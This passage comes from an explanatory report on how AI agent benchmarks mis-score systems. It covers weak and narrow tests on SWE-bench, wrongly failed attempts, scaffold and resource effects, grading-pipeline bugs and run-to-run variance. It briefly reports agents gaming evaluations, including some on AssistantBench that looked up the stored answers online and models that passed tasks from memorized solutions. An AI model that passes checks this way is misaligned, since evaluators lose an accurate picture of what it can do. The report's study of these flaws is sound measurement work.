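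SWE-bench has received the closest scrutiny. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write additional tests and ran them on the developers' fix and the agents' fixes. When an agent's fix behaved differently from the developers' fix, two of the researchers examined the case by hand.

One example comes from seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. A function that fits a curve to points had to handle missing values. The project's own test used data in which both coordinates had gaps. An agent from IBM removed the gaps from each coordinate separately and raised an error if the two resulting lists had different lengths. In the test they had the same length, so the fix passed. The function still fails when only one coordinate has a gap.

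In SWE-bench Verified, Yu and colleagues found 26 tasks with insufficient tests. Of the 584 agent fixes that had passed those tasks, 92 were wrong. The parser that reads the test results from the log was also faulty. It could mistake a comment such as "Regression for #9362" for the name of a test, and a corrected version exposed 79 wrong fixes.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) searched much harder. They first identified the lines of code that a fix affects and generated tests to run any of those lines that the existing tests had missed. Next, they had a language model write plausible but wrong fixes that passed every test so far, and generated new tests to catch them. They then ran both UTBoost's tests and their own on the top 30 agents' 11,041 fixes that had passed the original tests.

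| Result on SWE-bench Verified | UTBoost's tests | SWE-ABS's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks where at least one passing fix now fails | 10 of 500 | 251 of 500 |
| Passing fixes rejected | 105 (1.0%) | 2,184 (19.8%) |
| Average fall in an agent's score | 0.7 points | 14.6 points |
| Correlation between old and new ranking | 0.98 | 0.82 |

On the same fixes, one set of tests rejects one in a hundred and the other set rejects one in five. An audit like this finds only the errors its own tests can detect, so UTBoost's figure is best read as a minimum.

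The SWE-ABS figure could be too high, because stronger tests can reject correct work. The researchers inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 where their new tests demanded details of the developers' own fix. They revised or removed those tests before computing the final result. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) warns against reading 53 out of 500 as the share of correct fixes that the tests reject, because it counts tasks rather than fixes. Leaving out all 53 tasks still gives 1,683 rejected fixes and an average fall of 11.2 points, so most of the result doesn't depend on them.

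Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. In one task, agents had to change how Django, a framework for building websites, passes a password to the PostgreSQL database program. The developers' fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five agent fixes omitted this step and passed the original test, but failed a new one that used a non-text password. The conversion is good practice, but the bug report, as the researchers summarise it, doesn't mention such passwords, so the new test arguably checks for more than the task required. However, the researchers also read 100 rejected fixes and could assign a type of error to every one. Faulty logic accounted for 47 and incomplete fixes for 35.

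The wrong passes were spread unevenly across agents, so removing them changed the ranking. An even spread would have preserved it, as random mistakes in an answer key do. The leading agent lost 16.6 points, going from 78.8% to 62.2%, and dropped to fifth place. The runner-up lost 12 points and moved up to first. The top five had started within 2.4 points of one another, so even small differences in their losses could reorder them.

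A harder benchmark doesn't necessarily have better tests. The SWE-ABS tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points on a sample from SWE-bench Pro, a more difficult successor on which the best agent scored 45.9% at the time.

### Wrong fails

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked whether agents had really failed in 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two language models judged every attempt from its full trajectory, screenshots included. Two groups of people, who couldn't see the models' verdicts, then reviewed 104 of the attempts, including all those on which the models had disagreed.

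| Benchmark | What the program checks | Failures audited | Correct work rejected | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the machine and its applications | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | Answer text, web address and page content | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, with visual checks | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | Records and fields in business software | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | An answer found on the open web | 23 | 0 | 5 |
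| All five | | 150 | 16 | 7 |

Twenty-three of the 150 verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In one WebArena task, an agent correctly listed five book recommendations, but the text comparison rejected the list. In AssistantBench, an agent looking for a place to eat ran into an error on one search engine and a check that the user was human on another. An OSWorld task required the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

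With 150 cases, the true error rate could lie between about 10% and 22%. The estimate also depends on who reviews the attempts. On the 104 attempts that everyone reviewed, one of the models judged 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, and one of the human groups judged 20.2% wrong. The figures for single benchmarks are less certain. The audit found no wrong verdicts in WorkArena, but the true rate there could still be as high as about 14%. Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so the audit can't show how often the same five benchmarks wrongly pass an attempt.

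Websites also change after a benchmark's release. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 OSWorld tasks that use the Chrome browser no longer worked, because the scripts looked for page elements that had moved or disappeared. This lowered one agent's score on those tasks by 28 points.

Anthropic describes an even larger effect on CORE-Bench, where Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. The grader had rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", some instructions were ambiguous, and some tasks involved randomness that made the expected result impossible to reproduce. After corrections, and with a less restrictive scaffold, the score rose to 95%. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the 53-point gain came from the scaffold, so the whole gain can't be attributed to fixing the grading errors. The research group METR had told agents to reach a certain score on some tasks, but the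 grader required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instruction scored lower than models that ignored it.

Wrong fails matter more as agents improve. Suppose faults in a benchmark make 5% of its tasks impossible to pass. An agent that solves half of the other tasks fails 52.5% of the total, and about a tenth of its failures are due to those faults. An agent that solves 95% of the other tasks fails 9.75% of the total, but about half of its failures are due to the same faults, so they are a poor guide to what it can't do.

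### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to remove bad tasks from SWE-bench. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and kept 500. Over the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks.

The answer appeared in February 2026, in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

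- **Narrow tests (35.5%)** require one particular implementation. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The bug report never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.
- **Wide tests (18.8%)** require work that the task doesn't mention. One change to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three separate bugs. The task describes one of them, but the tests cover all three.
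- **Other flaws (5.1%)** didn't fit either description.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI reviewed. It chose tasks that a strong model often failed, and correct solutions are more likely to have been wrongly marked as failures in those tasks than in the rest of the benchmark. The review found 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If the other tasks are all sound, an agent that solved all of them and none of the flawed ones would score 83.6%, less than three percentage points above the best score at the time.

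Some models did pass flawed tasks, which was OpenAI's other reason for dropping the benchmark. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new Django setting called `edit_only`, which the task doesn't specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from a later version of Django. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory. Having seen a solution gives a model an advantage even when the tests are sound, but when the tests are too narrow, a model that hasn't seen it can pass only by guessing the right name.

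OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review supervised by a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and experienced engineers identified 249. Some tests are too strict, while others accept incomplete fixes.

The best models' pass rate on those tasks had meanwhile climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score only 70%, so at least 10 points of that 80.3% must come from broken tasks. Those passes may reflect weak tests, lucky guesses or memorized answers, and the score doesn't show which.

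The problem in both benchmarks comes from how they obtain their tests. Developers write tests to check the change they have just made, often after a long discussion with colleagues that the agent never sees. They have no reason to ask whether the tests would accept a different solution or catch a bad one. Epoch AI still runs SWE-bench Verified but labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

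### Which tasks have an end state that a program can check

The premise holds best for tasks that end in a definite set of records, such as a booking, a refund or a completed form. The task writer can state in advance what should change, and a program can check that everything else stayed the same. The errors in τ-bench are serious, but most can be fixed. For example, an evaluator could require a "yes" from the customer before the booking call, since this is easy to find in the trajectory. The evaluator could also report the score of an agent that does nothing alongside the other scores.

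Software is harder to check because nobody can list all the correct programs, so tests can only sample a program's behaviour. Adding tests catches more wrong fixes but may also reject more correct ones. Anthropic advises benchmark developers to keep a reference solution that passes every check, to prove that the task is solvable. SWE-bench has always had one, the fix written by the project's own developers, but it can't reveal a test that is too narrow because the test was written to suit it. Finding narrow tests requires a second correct solution, written independently, and a few plausible wrong solutions are needed to see whether the tests catch them. With this extra work, automated tests can check code well enough to be useful, but probably not well enough to distinguish agents whose scores differ by a point or two.

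A question about the live web has a checkable answer only while the answer stays true and the pages stay online. An evaluator can store copies of the pages, but then the test leaves out the changes to the web that an agent would face in use.

Other tasks have no single end state to check. Two experts may disagree about whether a research report is comprehensive, and a polite refusal can leave the same records as a rude one. These tasks need human reviewers or a model judge, and a model judge makes mistakes of its own. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, the two model judges agreed on 92.7% of all verdicts. On the 104 attempts that people also reviewed, agreement between models and people was only 0.19 to 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Those attempts included every case on which the models disagreed, so they were harder than average. Without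 screenshots, the models found fewer cases of wrongly rejected work, with one finding 8 instead of 14 and the other 6 instead of 10.

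## Whether the score belongs to the model or to the software around it

Even if every task were checked perfectly, it would still be unclear whether the total score measures the model or the software around it. Leaderboards usually list the score under the model's name, which is nearly accurate for static tests. Evaluators choose a prompt and a few settings, but they can use the same ones for every model. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* points out that the computer running a static test doesn't affect the result.

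When an agent is tested, the benchmark supplies little more than the task and the environment. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the scaffold, the software around the model, selects what the model reads at each step, including any notes kept from earlier steps. Two scaffolds can therefore give the same model different input from the first step. The scaffold also determines which of the model's proposed actions are carried out, whether the agent retries after an error and when it stops.

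The score also depends on the budget of time, memory and tokens that the evaluator sets, and on the grading pipeline, which is the code that triggers grading and logs, prices and stores the runs. Changing either can change the score even if the model stays the same.

### One model in several scaffolds

Until recently, evaluators had little data on how much the scaffold matters, because they rarely ran several models in the same one. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) set out to provide that data in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. Their leaderboard, HAL, covers 9 models on 9 benchmarks and took 21,730 runs, which cost about $40,000.

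On Online Mind2Web, a test of browsing on live websites, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use scaffold and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. Scaffolds written for a specific benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers using the papers' code and data, and in 11 of 12 on a small subset of SWE-bench Verified.

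HAL's team had assumed that models and scaffolds were only loosely connected. In the simplest version of that idea,

score = model's strength + scaffold's contribution

and the difference between two models is the same in every scaffold. One standard scaffold would then be enough to rank them. In December 2025 the researcher Nicholas Carlini showed the team that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on CORE-Bench in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding scaffold, than in CORE-Agent, HAL's standard one. The team confirmed this in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* and gave figures for three more models.

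| Model | In CORE-Agent | In Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | about 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

Opus 4.1 is first in one column and last in the other. The table also explains Opus 4.5's rise from 42% to 95% on this benchmark. Changing the scaffold added 36 points, and correcting the grading added the other 17. HAL's team doesn't know why the scaffold made such a difference. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models for Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may hinder stronger ones.

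An even more prominent case comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small, unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports September 2026 results from two scaffolds. The standard scaffold gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard scaffold and 99.9% with the adapter. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% and 100%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

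The Next Web's report on the September scores, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the scaffold's role in its title. ARC Prize says the adapter lets the model build on its own earlier reasoning but gives no help with the games themselves. But the 62.7% isn't the score of the model alone either, because the standard scaffold is itself restrictive.

The scaffold also changed how much reasoning effort mattered. In the standard scaffold, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% depending on the effort setting. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including no reasoning effort.

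Such settings can also determine which company is ahead. In August 2026 Claude Opus 5 held the ARC-AGI-3 record with 30.2%. The Decoder then reported that OpenAI had scored 38.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol outside the official test environment, by preserving the model's reasoning and condensing its history. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, saw "a potential parity issue" in letting each company use its own settings, but he would accept this if the settings and the cost were clearly reported.

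### How much ordinary scaffolds differ

These cases may not be typical, because striking results are the ones that get written up. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) asked whether changing the scaffold alters the results any more than running the same agent again. They ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified in three popular coding scaffolds: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line.

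On the 45 hardest tasks, rerunning the same model and scaffold (the software around the model) changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the median over pairs of runs. Changing the scaffold also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%. No scaffold consistently scored highest. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average over four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends 800. The scaffold affected cost more than the score. For one model, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest.

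An average near zero can hide large effects on individual models. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points. A likely cause is that OpenCode doesn't ask the model to continue when a reply hits the length limit. Of the 34 attempts that ended with such a reply, 33 failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks, but the gap was under 2 points on the larger set.

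Liu and Han are sceptical of the bigger differences in earlier work, most of which come from single runs. In one study they cite, five scaffolds around the same model spanned 27.4 points. But one of them scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one, so the comparison partly measured how well each scaffold was connected. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which several of the five scaffolds it compared started SWE-bench tasks in the wrong Python environment and the agents wasted steps on the resulting errors.

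METR got a result much like Liu and Han's on a different measure, the time horizon, which measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do by how long they take people. METR (2026) expected sceptics to ask why it used its own simple scaffolds when companies had put so much work into theirs. It therefore tested Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a bare loop of acting and looking at the result. Claude Code did better in 50.7% of random resamplings of the data, almost an even split. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex scaffold beat METR's own in only 14.5% of resamplings.

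Opus 4.5 thus gained 36 points from Claude Code on CORE-Bench but nothing measurable from it here. The two results are compatible if CORE-Agent was limiting the model's performance. A strong model seems to need fairly little from a scaffold, but it can lose a lot when the scaffold leaves out something it needs, such as its earlier reasoning or the rest of a cut-off reply. That would explain why three well-maintained scaffolds differ so little on average while a poorly matched one can halve a score.

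Liu and Han's data is too narrow to support extending their finding to all agents, though. Most of it concerns bug fixing, and their two other benchmarks, on spreadsheets and data analysis, used a single model. Zhang and colleagues tested four scaffolds on six benchmarks, which included customer service and office work spread over several days, and collected 52,168 trajectories. The ranking of the scaffolds varied with both the model and the benchmark.

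### Memory, time and reasoning

The computing resources available to an agent that writes and runs programs can affect its score. Anthropic noticed this when its results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks done through a command line, didn't match the official leaderboard. Each task has a recommended amount of memory and processor time. Anthropic's system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded that amount, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief overruns.

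Anthropic then ran the same Claude model in the same scaffold under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit. The score rose by 6 points from the strictest setting to the loosest. Between strict enforcement and three times the recommended resources, crashes and similar faults fell from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%, but the change in score was within chance variation because most of the agents that crashed were failing anyway. Beyond that level, faults fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, so most of the extra passes can't have come from preventing faults. The additional memory let the agent use methods that would otherwise have been impossible.

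One task asks for a statistical model called a Bayesian network. Some AI models start by installing a large collection of data-science software, which uses up the memory before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library. A tight memory limit favours the models that write their own mathematics, while a generous one leaves room for the installation, so the choice of limit can give one model an advantage over another.

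The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to distrust leads of under 3 points on agent leaderboards until they know the setups matched. The problem seems fixable. Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since used Anthropic's method to set time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, and they report fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0.

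Developers can also let a model reason for longer before it acts. The HAL paper's abstract says that higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, but the results section reports only that accuracy was equal or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about that many if effort made no difference. Surprisingly, more reasoning didn't reliably help, but the data don't show that it did harm. For Anthropic's models, "high" effort meant only 4,096 tokens of reasoning.

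### What HAL's logs contained

Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search 1,634 trajectories from three benchmarks for specified kinds of behaviour, and checked a sample of its findings by hand. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent met at least one obstacle it hadn't caused, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. These obstacles didn't necessarily cause the failures, but all of the failures count against the model in its score.

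Some failures came from contradictory instructions. AssistantBench requires agents to return a blank answer if they can't find the information, but the scaffold required them to return an answer anyway and set a separate marker to "false". Some models therefore explained why they were abstaining, and the grader marked the explanation as a wrong answer.

The logs also contained passes that should not count. In eight cases on AssistantBench, agents found the stored answer online. On τ-bench's airline tasks, a scaffold from the benchmark's official repository gave the model worked examples, some of which were actual test tasks. HAL's team discovered the leak only after paying for the runs, and withdrew the results.

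### Conversations that nobody graded

HAL published its logs, which allowed an outsider to check HAL itself. In March 2026, the leaderboard page *TAU-bench Airline* ranked o4-mini with high reasoning effort first of 26 entries, with 56%, when run in Tool-Calling, a scaffold written for the benchmark. The same model ranked 24th, with 18%, when run in the Generalist, HAL's general-purpose scaffold. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) compared the two scaffolds across all nine models that HAL had run in both, using the 41 tasks that require an agent to consult or change the database. The Generalist scored 13 points lower overall, and lower for eight of the nine models. One possible explanation is that general-purpose agents perform much worse on specialised work.

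The grading pipeline had produced most of that gap. In τ-bench, the grader runs only when a conversation formally ends, either because the agent hands the customer over to a human or because the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist works through its own loop, sends one closing message and exits. The simulated customer usually doesn't answer that message with the signal, so the grader never runs and the system stores a zero, the same score as a failure. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's conversations and 51% of the Generalist's.

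Liu replayed the agents' recorded tool calls in the benchmark's own environment and applied the original rule, without rerunning the agents. The Generalist's accuracy rose from 30% to 43% while Tool-Calling's barely changed, which closed the gap.

The newly passed conversations were not necessarily all solved tasks. Most of the gain comes from tasks where the correct agent only reads the database, so an agent that does nothing also passes, whichever scaffold it uses. On tasks that require a change, the Generalist rose from 28% to 33%, and the agent had made the required change in all 23 newly passed conversations. The scaffolds tie only in their totals. The Generalist still trails for seven of the nine models, usually by a few points, and leads by about ten for the other two. Liu's correction doesn't cover CORE-Bench or SWE-bench, where HAL also found the Generalist weaker.

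Liu found three more errors in HAL and in τ²-bench, and proposed a cheap check for each kind.

| What went wrong | Size of the effect | Proposed check |
|---|---|---|
| The grader never saw half of the Generalist's conversations | 30% instead of 43% | Publish the share of attempts that the grader scored |
| The cost column counted some calls to the model twice | Exactly double in 70 of 134 runs | Count each call once, and print the ratio of the raw total to the corrected one |
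| The archive stored the grader's actions as the agent's | 68% of 2,334 airline records | Label every action with who produced it |
| Newer grading code changed old scores | −7 to +2.5 points on airline tasks, up to −82 on telecom tasks | Name the grader's version beside each score, and publish what re-grading changed |

The doubled costs come from logging software that can record a call twice, once in a wrapper and once in the model provider's own library, and HAL's program added both records. Only some runs produced both, so the error changed how systems compared on cost. The leaderboard lists one run of Claude Opus 4.1 at $149.98, although it cost $74.99, and either figure looks believable for fifty airline tasks.

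The grader works out the expected database by running the reference solution in the agent's own environment. That environment adds every action to the same list, so the grader's actions ended up in the archive with the agent's. In 58 records, the agent had called no tools, yet the archive shows the complete correct sequence. A researcher who studied those records, or trained a model on them, would be using the reference solution instead of the agent's behavior.

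Re-grading means scoring saved trajectories again with newer code. For τ²-bench's banking tasks, the developers had announced a correction and published scores from before and after it. Even so, one model moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth. The telecom scores changed because of a bug. The program identified a certain type of run by the agent's name, and four files used a slightly different name. It rebuilt their environment without the customer's tools, so the customer's actions failed on replay and the scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The program warned about individual calls but printed the new scores without a warning.

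Liu reported the three HAL errors on 3 September 2026. Within five weeks the HAL maintainers had reproduced all of them and added notes to the leaderboard, which now lists the Generalist's airline scores as a lower bound. In early November the archived records and the costs were still uncorrected, and the τ-bench and τ²-bench maintainers had not replied. Liu wants the archive to include a list of known errors so that people who download it will see them.

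Two leaderboards are too few to show how common such errors are. Liu infers that there are more from how the benchmarks work. Other interactive benchmarks also grade a run only after it ends, and every new scaffold has its own way of ending a run. The errors are also easy to make. Liu's own first audit, for example, overlooked 73 conversations that the grader had scored.

### What benchmark papers disclose

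A reader could allow for some of this if reports described the whole setup. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began with two reports that gave the same model SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart. The reports used different scaffolds, and after an afternoon of reading, the researchers still couldn't tell which score to cite.

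They then examined the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four static ones. Each paper got 0, 0.5 or 1 for how fully it described the benchmark version, the scaffold, the model settings, the cost and the types of failure. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the static ones 0.66. None of the agent papers reported what its runs cost, and none identified the exact software environment in a way that let others restore it.

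One person did all the scoring in a single pass, and several scores were close calls. The sample also left out τ-bench, which does give its costs. The gap between the agent and static averages comes from categories other than the scaffold, above all cost and benchmark version. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the scaffold category, which doesn't apply to static tests, pulls the agent average down, but their table contradicts this, since the average would be 0.36 without that category. The audit covers only the papers that introduced these benchmarks, so it can't show how well later leaderboard entries describe their setups.

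### One standard scaffold, or whole systems

Evaluators can deal with the problem either by running every model in the same scaffold, as HAL did, or by ranking complete systems and naming all their parts.

A standard scaffold removes one difference between the entries and stops a company from winning through better software alone. But the choice of scaffold can decide the winner, as it did on CORE-Bench. Dong and colleagues note that a model can look capable in one scaffold and incapable in another because each gives it access to different information and actions. A standard scaffold can also become outdated if instructions written for weaker models hold back newer ones. After the CORE-Bench result, HAL's team began to consider scaffolds suited to particular models.

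Ranking whole systems avoids assuming that the scaffold has no effect on the score. Epoch AI reports Terminal-Bench scores this way, for each combination of model and agent software. These scores are more useful to buyers, who will use such a combination, but less useful for comparing models, since a higher score may come from either the model or the software. Companies can also train a model to suit their own scaffold, and the benefit may not carry over to others. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on one scaffold's trajectories lost as much as 29 points in another.

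Whole systems are the better default for a public leaderboard, because an entry that names the model, scaffold, budget and grader version is at least labelled correctly. Crediting a lead to the model alone requires more evidence that the lead holds in several competent scaffolds. In Liu and Han's results on the 45 hard tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 to 38 tasks in all three scaffolds, and none of the other six models passed more than 27 in any of them, so that lead clearly belongs to the model. The order of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4-Preview, however, depended on the scaffold. DeepSeek's model passed more tasks in OpenCode, HY4-Preview passed more in mini-SWE-agent, and they tied in Claude Code.

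## How much one run tells about an agent

Most researchers run an agent once on each task and report the share it passes, as Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus point out in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026). Suppose an agent passes 80% of 500 tasks. Its score might have been different on another set of tasks, or on a second run of the same tasks. An image classifier's score varies only with the choice of images. Running the agent again reduces the uncertainty from run-to-run variation, but not the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

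### The error in an average

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger set that nobody has written down. For n pass-or-fail tasks and an average score s, the standard error is then

SE = √(s(1 − s) / n)

A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 76.5% to 83.5%. The same score would have a standard error of 3.1 points on HumanEval's 164 problems and 5.7 points on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks.

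The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Reading tests often include several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. On one such test, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one given by the simple formula. SWE-bench takes many tasks from the same software projects, so the simple formula may understate the standard error there too.

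To separate the two kinds of luck, let p be the agent's chance of passing a given task. Then

variance of the average = (variance of p between tasks + average of p(1 − p)) / n

The variance of p comes from the choice of tasks, and p(1 − p) comes from chance differences between runs of the same task. Running every task K times divides only the p(1 − p) part by K. In Miller's example, where the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two runs per task cut the total variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

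A hypothetical agent A has an 80% chance of solving each task, while agent B always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest. On 500 tasks, both scores have a standard error of 1.8 points, and the two agents could not be distinguished from a single run of each. For A, all of that error comes from chance variation between runs, so ten runs per task would reduce it to 0.6 points. For B, all of it comes from the choice of tasks, so more runs would not reduce it.

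### Why two runs of the same agent differ

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three coding models in two scaffolds and at two temperature settings. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 attempts in total. The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% in one scaffold, but its runs ranged from 31.6% to 37.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Miller's formula gives a total standard error of 2.1 points for that score. Because variances add, about half of the variance in a single run's score came from differences between runs and half from the choice of tasks.

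The runs usually diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory. Everything a model writes depends on the text before it, so one different word can change the next tool call, and the result of that call changes what the model reads next. In one task, agents had to change Django's Paginator, which divides a long list into pages. Two runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. Then one wrote "Let me search", searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The other wrote "Let me check", searched the whole folder, read more of the code and passed.

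Runs of the same agent have more chances to diverge on longer tasks. Suppose a run has a 5% chance at each step of leaving the course that an earlier run took. The flight booking described earlier took 11 steps, and two runs of that length would match throughout 57% of the time. Over 100 steps, they would match less than 1% of the time. Many of those differences are harmless, because different paths can lead to the same end state, but some are not. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reports a task on which one run earned 19 of 28 points and another run of the same agent earned none. Results varied most on tasks that involved several applications.

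Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token, doesn't guarantee identical runs. The Django runs used that setting and still diverged. Small rounding differences remain, and they depend on the hardware and on which other requests the computer is processing at the same time. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores, since this changes the system under test. In one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview scored 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

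Repeated runs are the better remedy, but they are expensive. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an evaluator needs about nine runs per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gain, and 36 runs for a 1-point gain. On 500 tasks, 36 runs means 18,000 attempts per agent. Even then, the evaluator learns only which agent is better on those 500 tasks, and would also need more tasks to support a claim about fixing bugs in general.

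### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent's overall score can stay stable across runs while its results on individual tasks vary. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated the same test of a coding agent five times, and the agent's overall index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Yet the agent passed 15 of the 32 scenarios every time, failed one every time, and gave mixed results on the other 16, where the variations largely cancelled out in the average.

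Random failures can average out in a benchmark score, but they still affect the customer whose request goes wrong. Suppose agent A has an independent 80% chance of handling a request correctly on each attempt. If eight customers bring it the same request, the chance that it serves all eight correctly is 0.8⁸, or about 0.17. Agent B also averages 80%, but it always succeeds on 80% of requests and always fails on the rest, so a company could find out which requests not to give it.

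Yao and colleagues introduced a measure of this with τ-bench. They call it pass^k, and it is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If c of n recorded attempts at a task passed, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The pass^k formula counts groups of attempts in the same way as the pass@k formula from HumanEval. If 8 of 10 attempts passed, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only passes, so pass^5 is 0.22. Pass@5 for the same record is 1, because with only two failures, every group of five includes at least one pass.

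The two measures rank the imaginary agents in opposite order. B gets 0.8 on both. A gets 0.17 on pass^8 but almost exactly 1 on pass@8, because it hardly ever fails eight times in a row. Pass@k suits work in which someone can test several attempts and keep a good one. An airline customer usually gets one attempt, and a wrong cancellation may be hard to undo.

Real agents fall between having an equal chance of passing every task and getting the same result every time they repeat a task. GPT-4o passed 61.2% of τ-bench's retail tasks on average, but its pass^8, the chance of passing a task in all eight of eight runs, was a little under 25%. With the same average, pass^8 would have been 2% in the first case and 61% in the second. An evaluator therefore can't work out pass^k from the average score and has to repeat the runs. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports five runs of Anthropic's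 Sonnet on each of 87 tasks. Sonnet passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 of them every time.

Problems outside the agent can also lower pass^k. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) examines three possible causes of unreliable results: randomness, ambiguous instructions and changes in the agent's plan. If the instructions don't specify which of two files to edit but the grader accepts only one, an agent that makes a reasonable choice each time may pass one run and fail the next.

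### Twelve measures of reliability

Pass^k measures only whether an agent succeeds again under the same conditions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) drew on how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants and cars to develop a broader measure with four dimensions and twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Metrics | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, same kinds of action, same order of actions, similar use of resources | Five runs of each task |
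| Robustness | Resistance to faults, to changes in the environment and to rewording | Simulated timeouts and errors, renamed data fields and new date formats, five paraphrases of each task |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | The agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task |
| Safety | Compliance with rules, severity of harm | A language model reads the trajectory and looks for violations |

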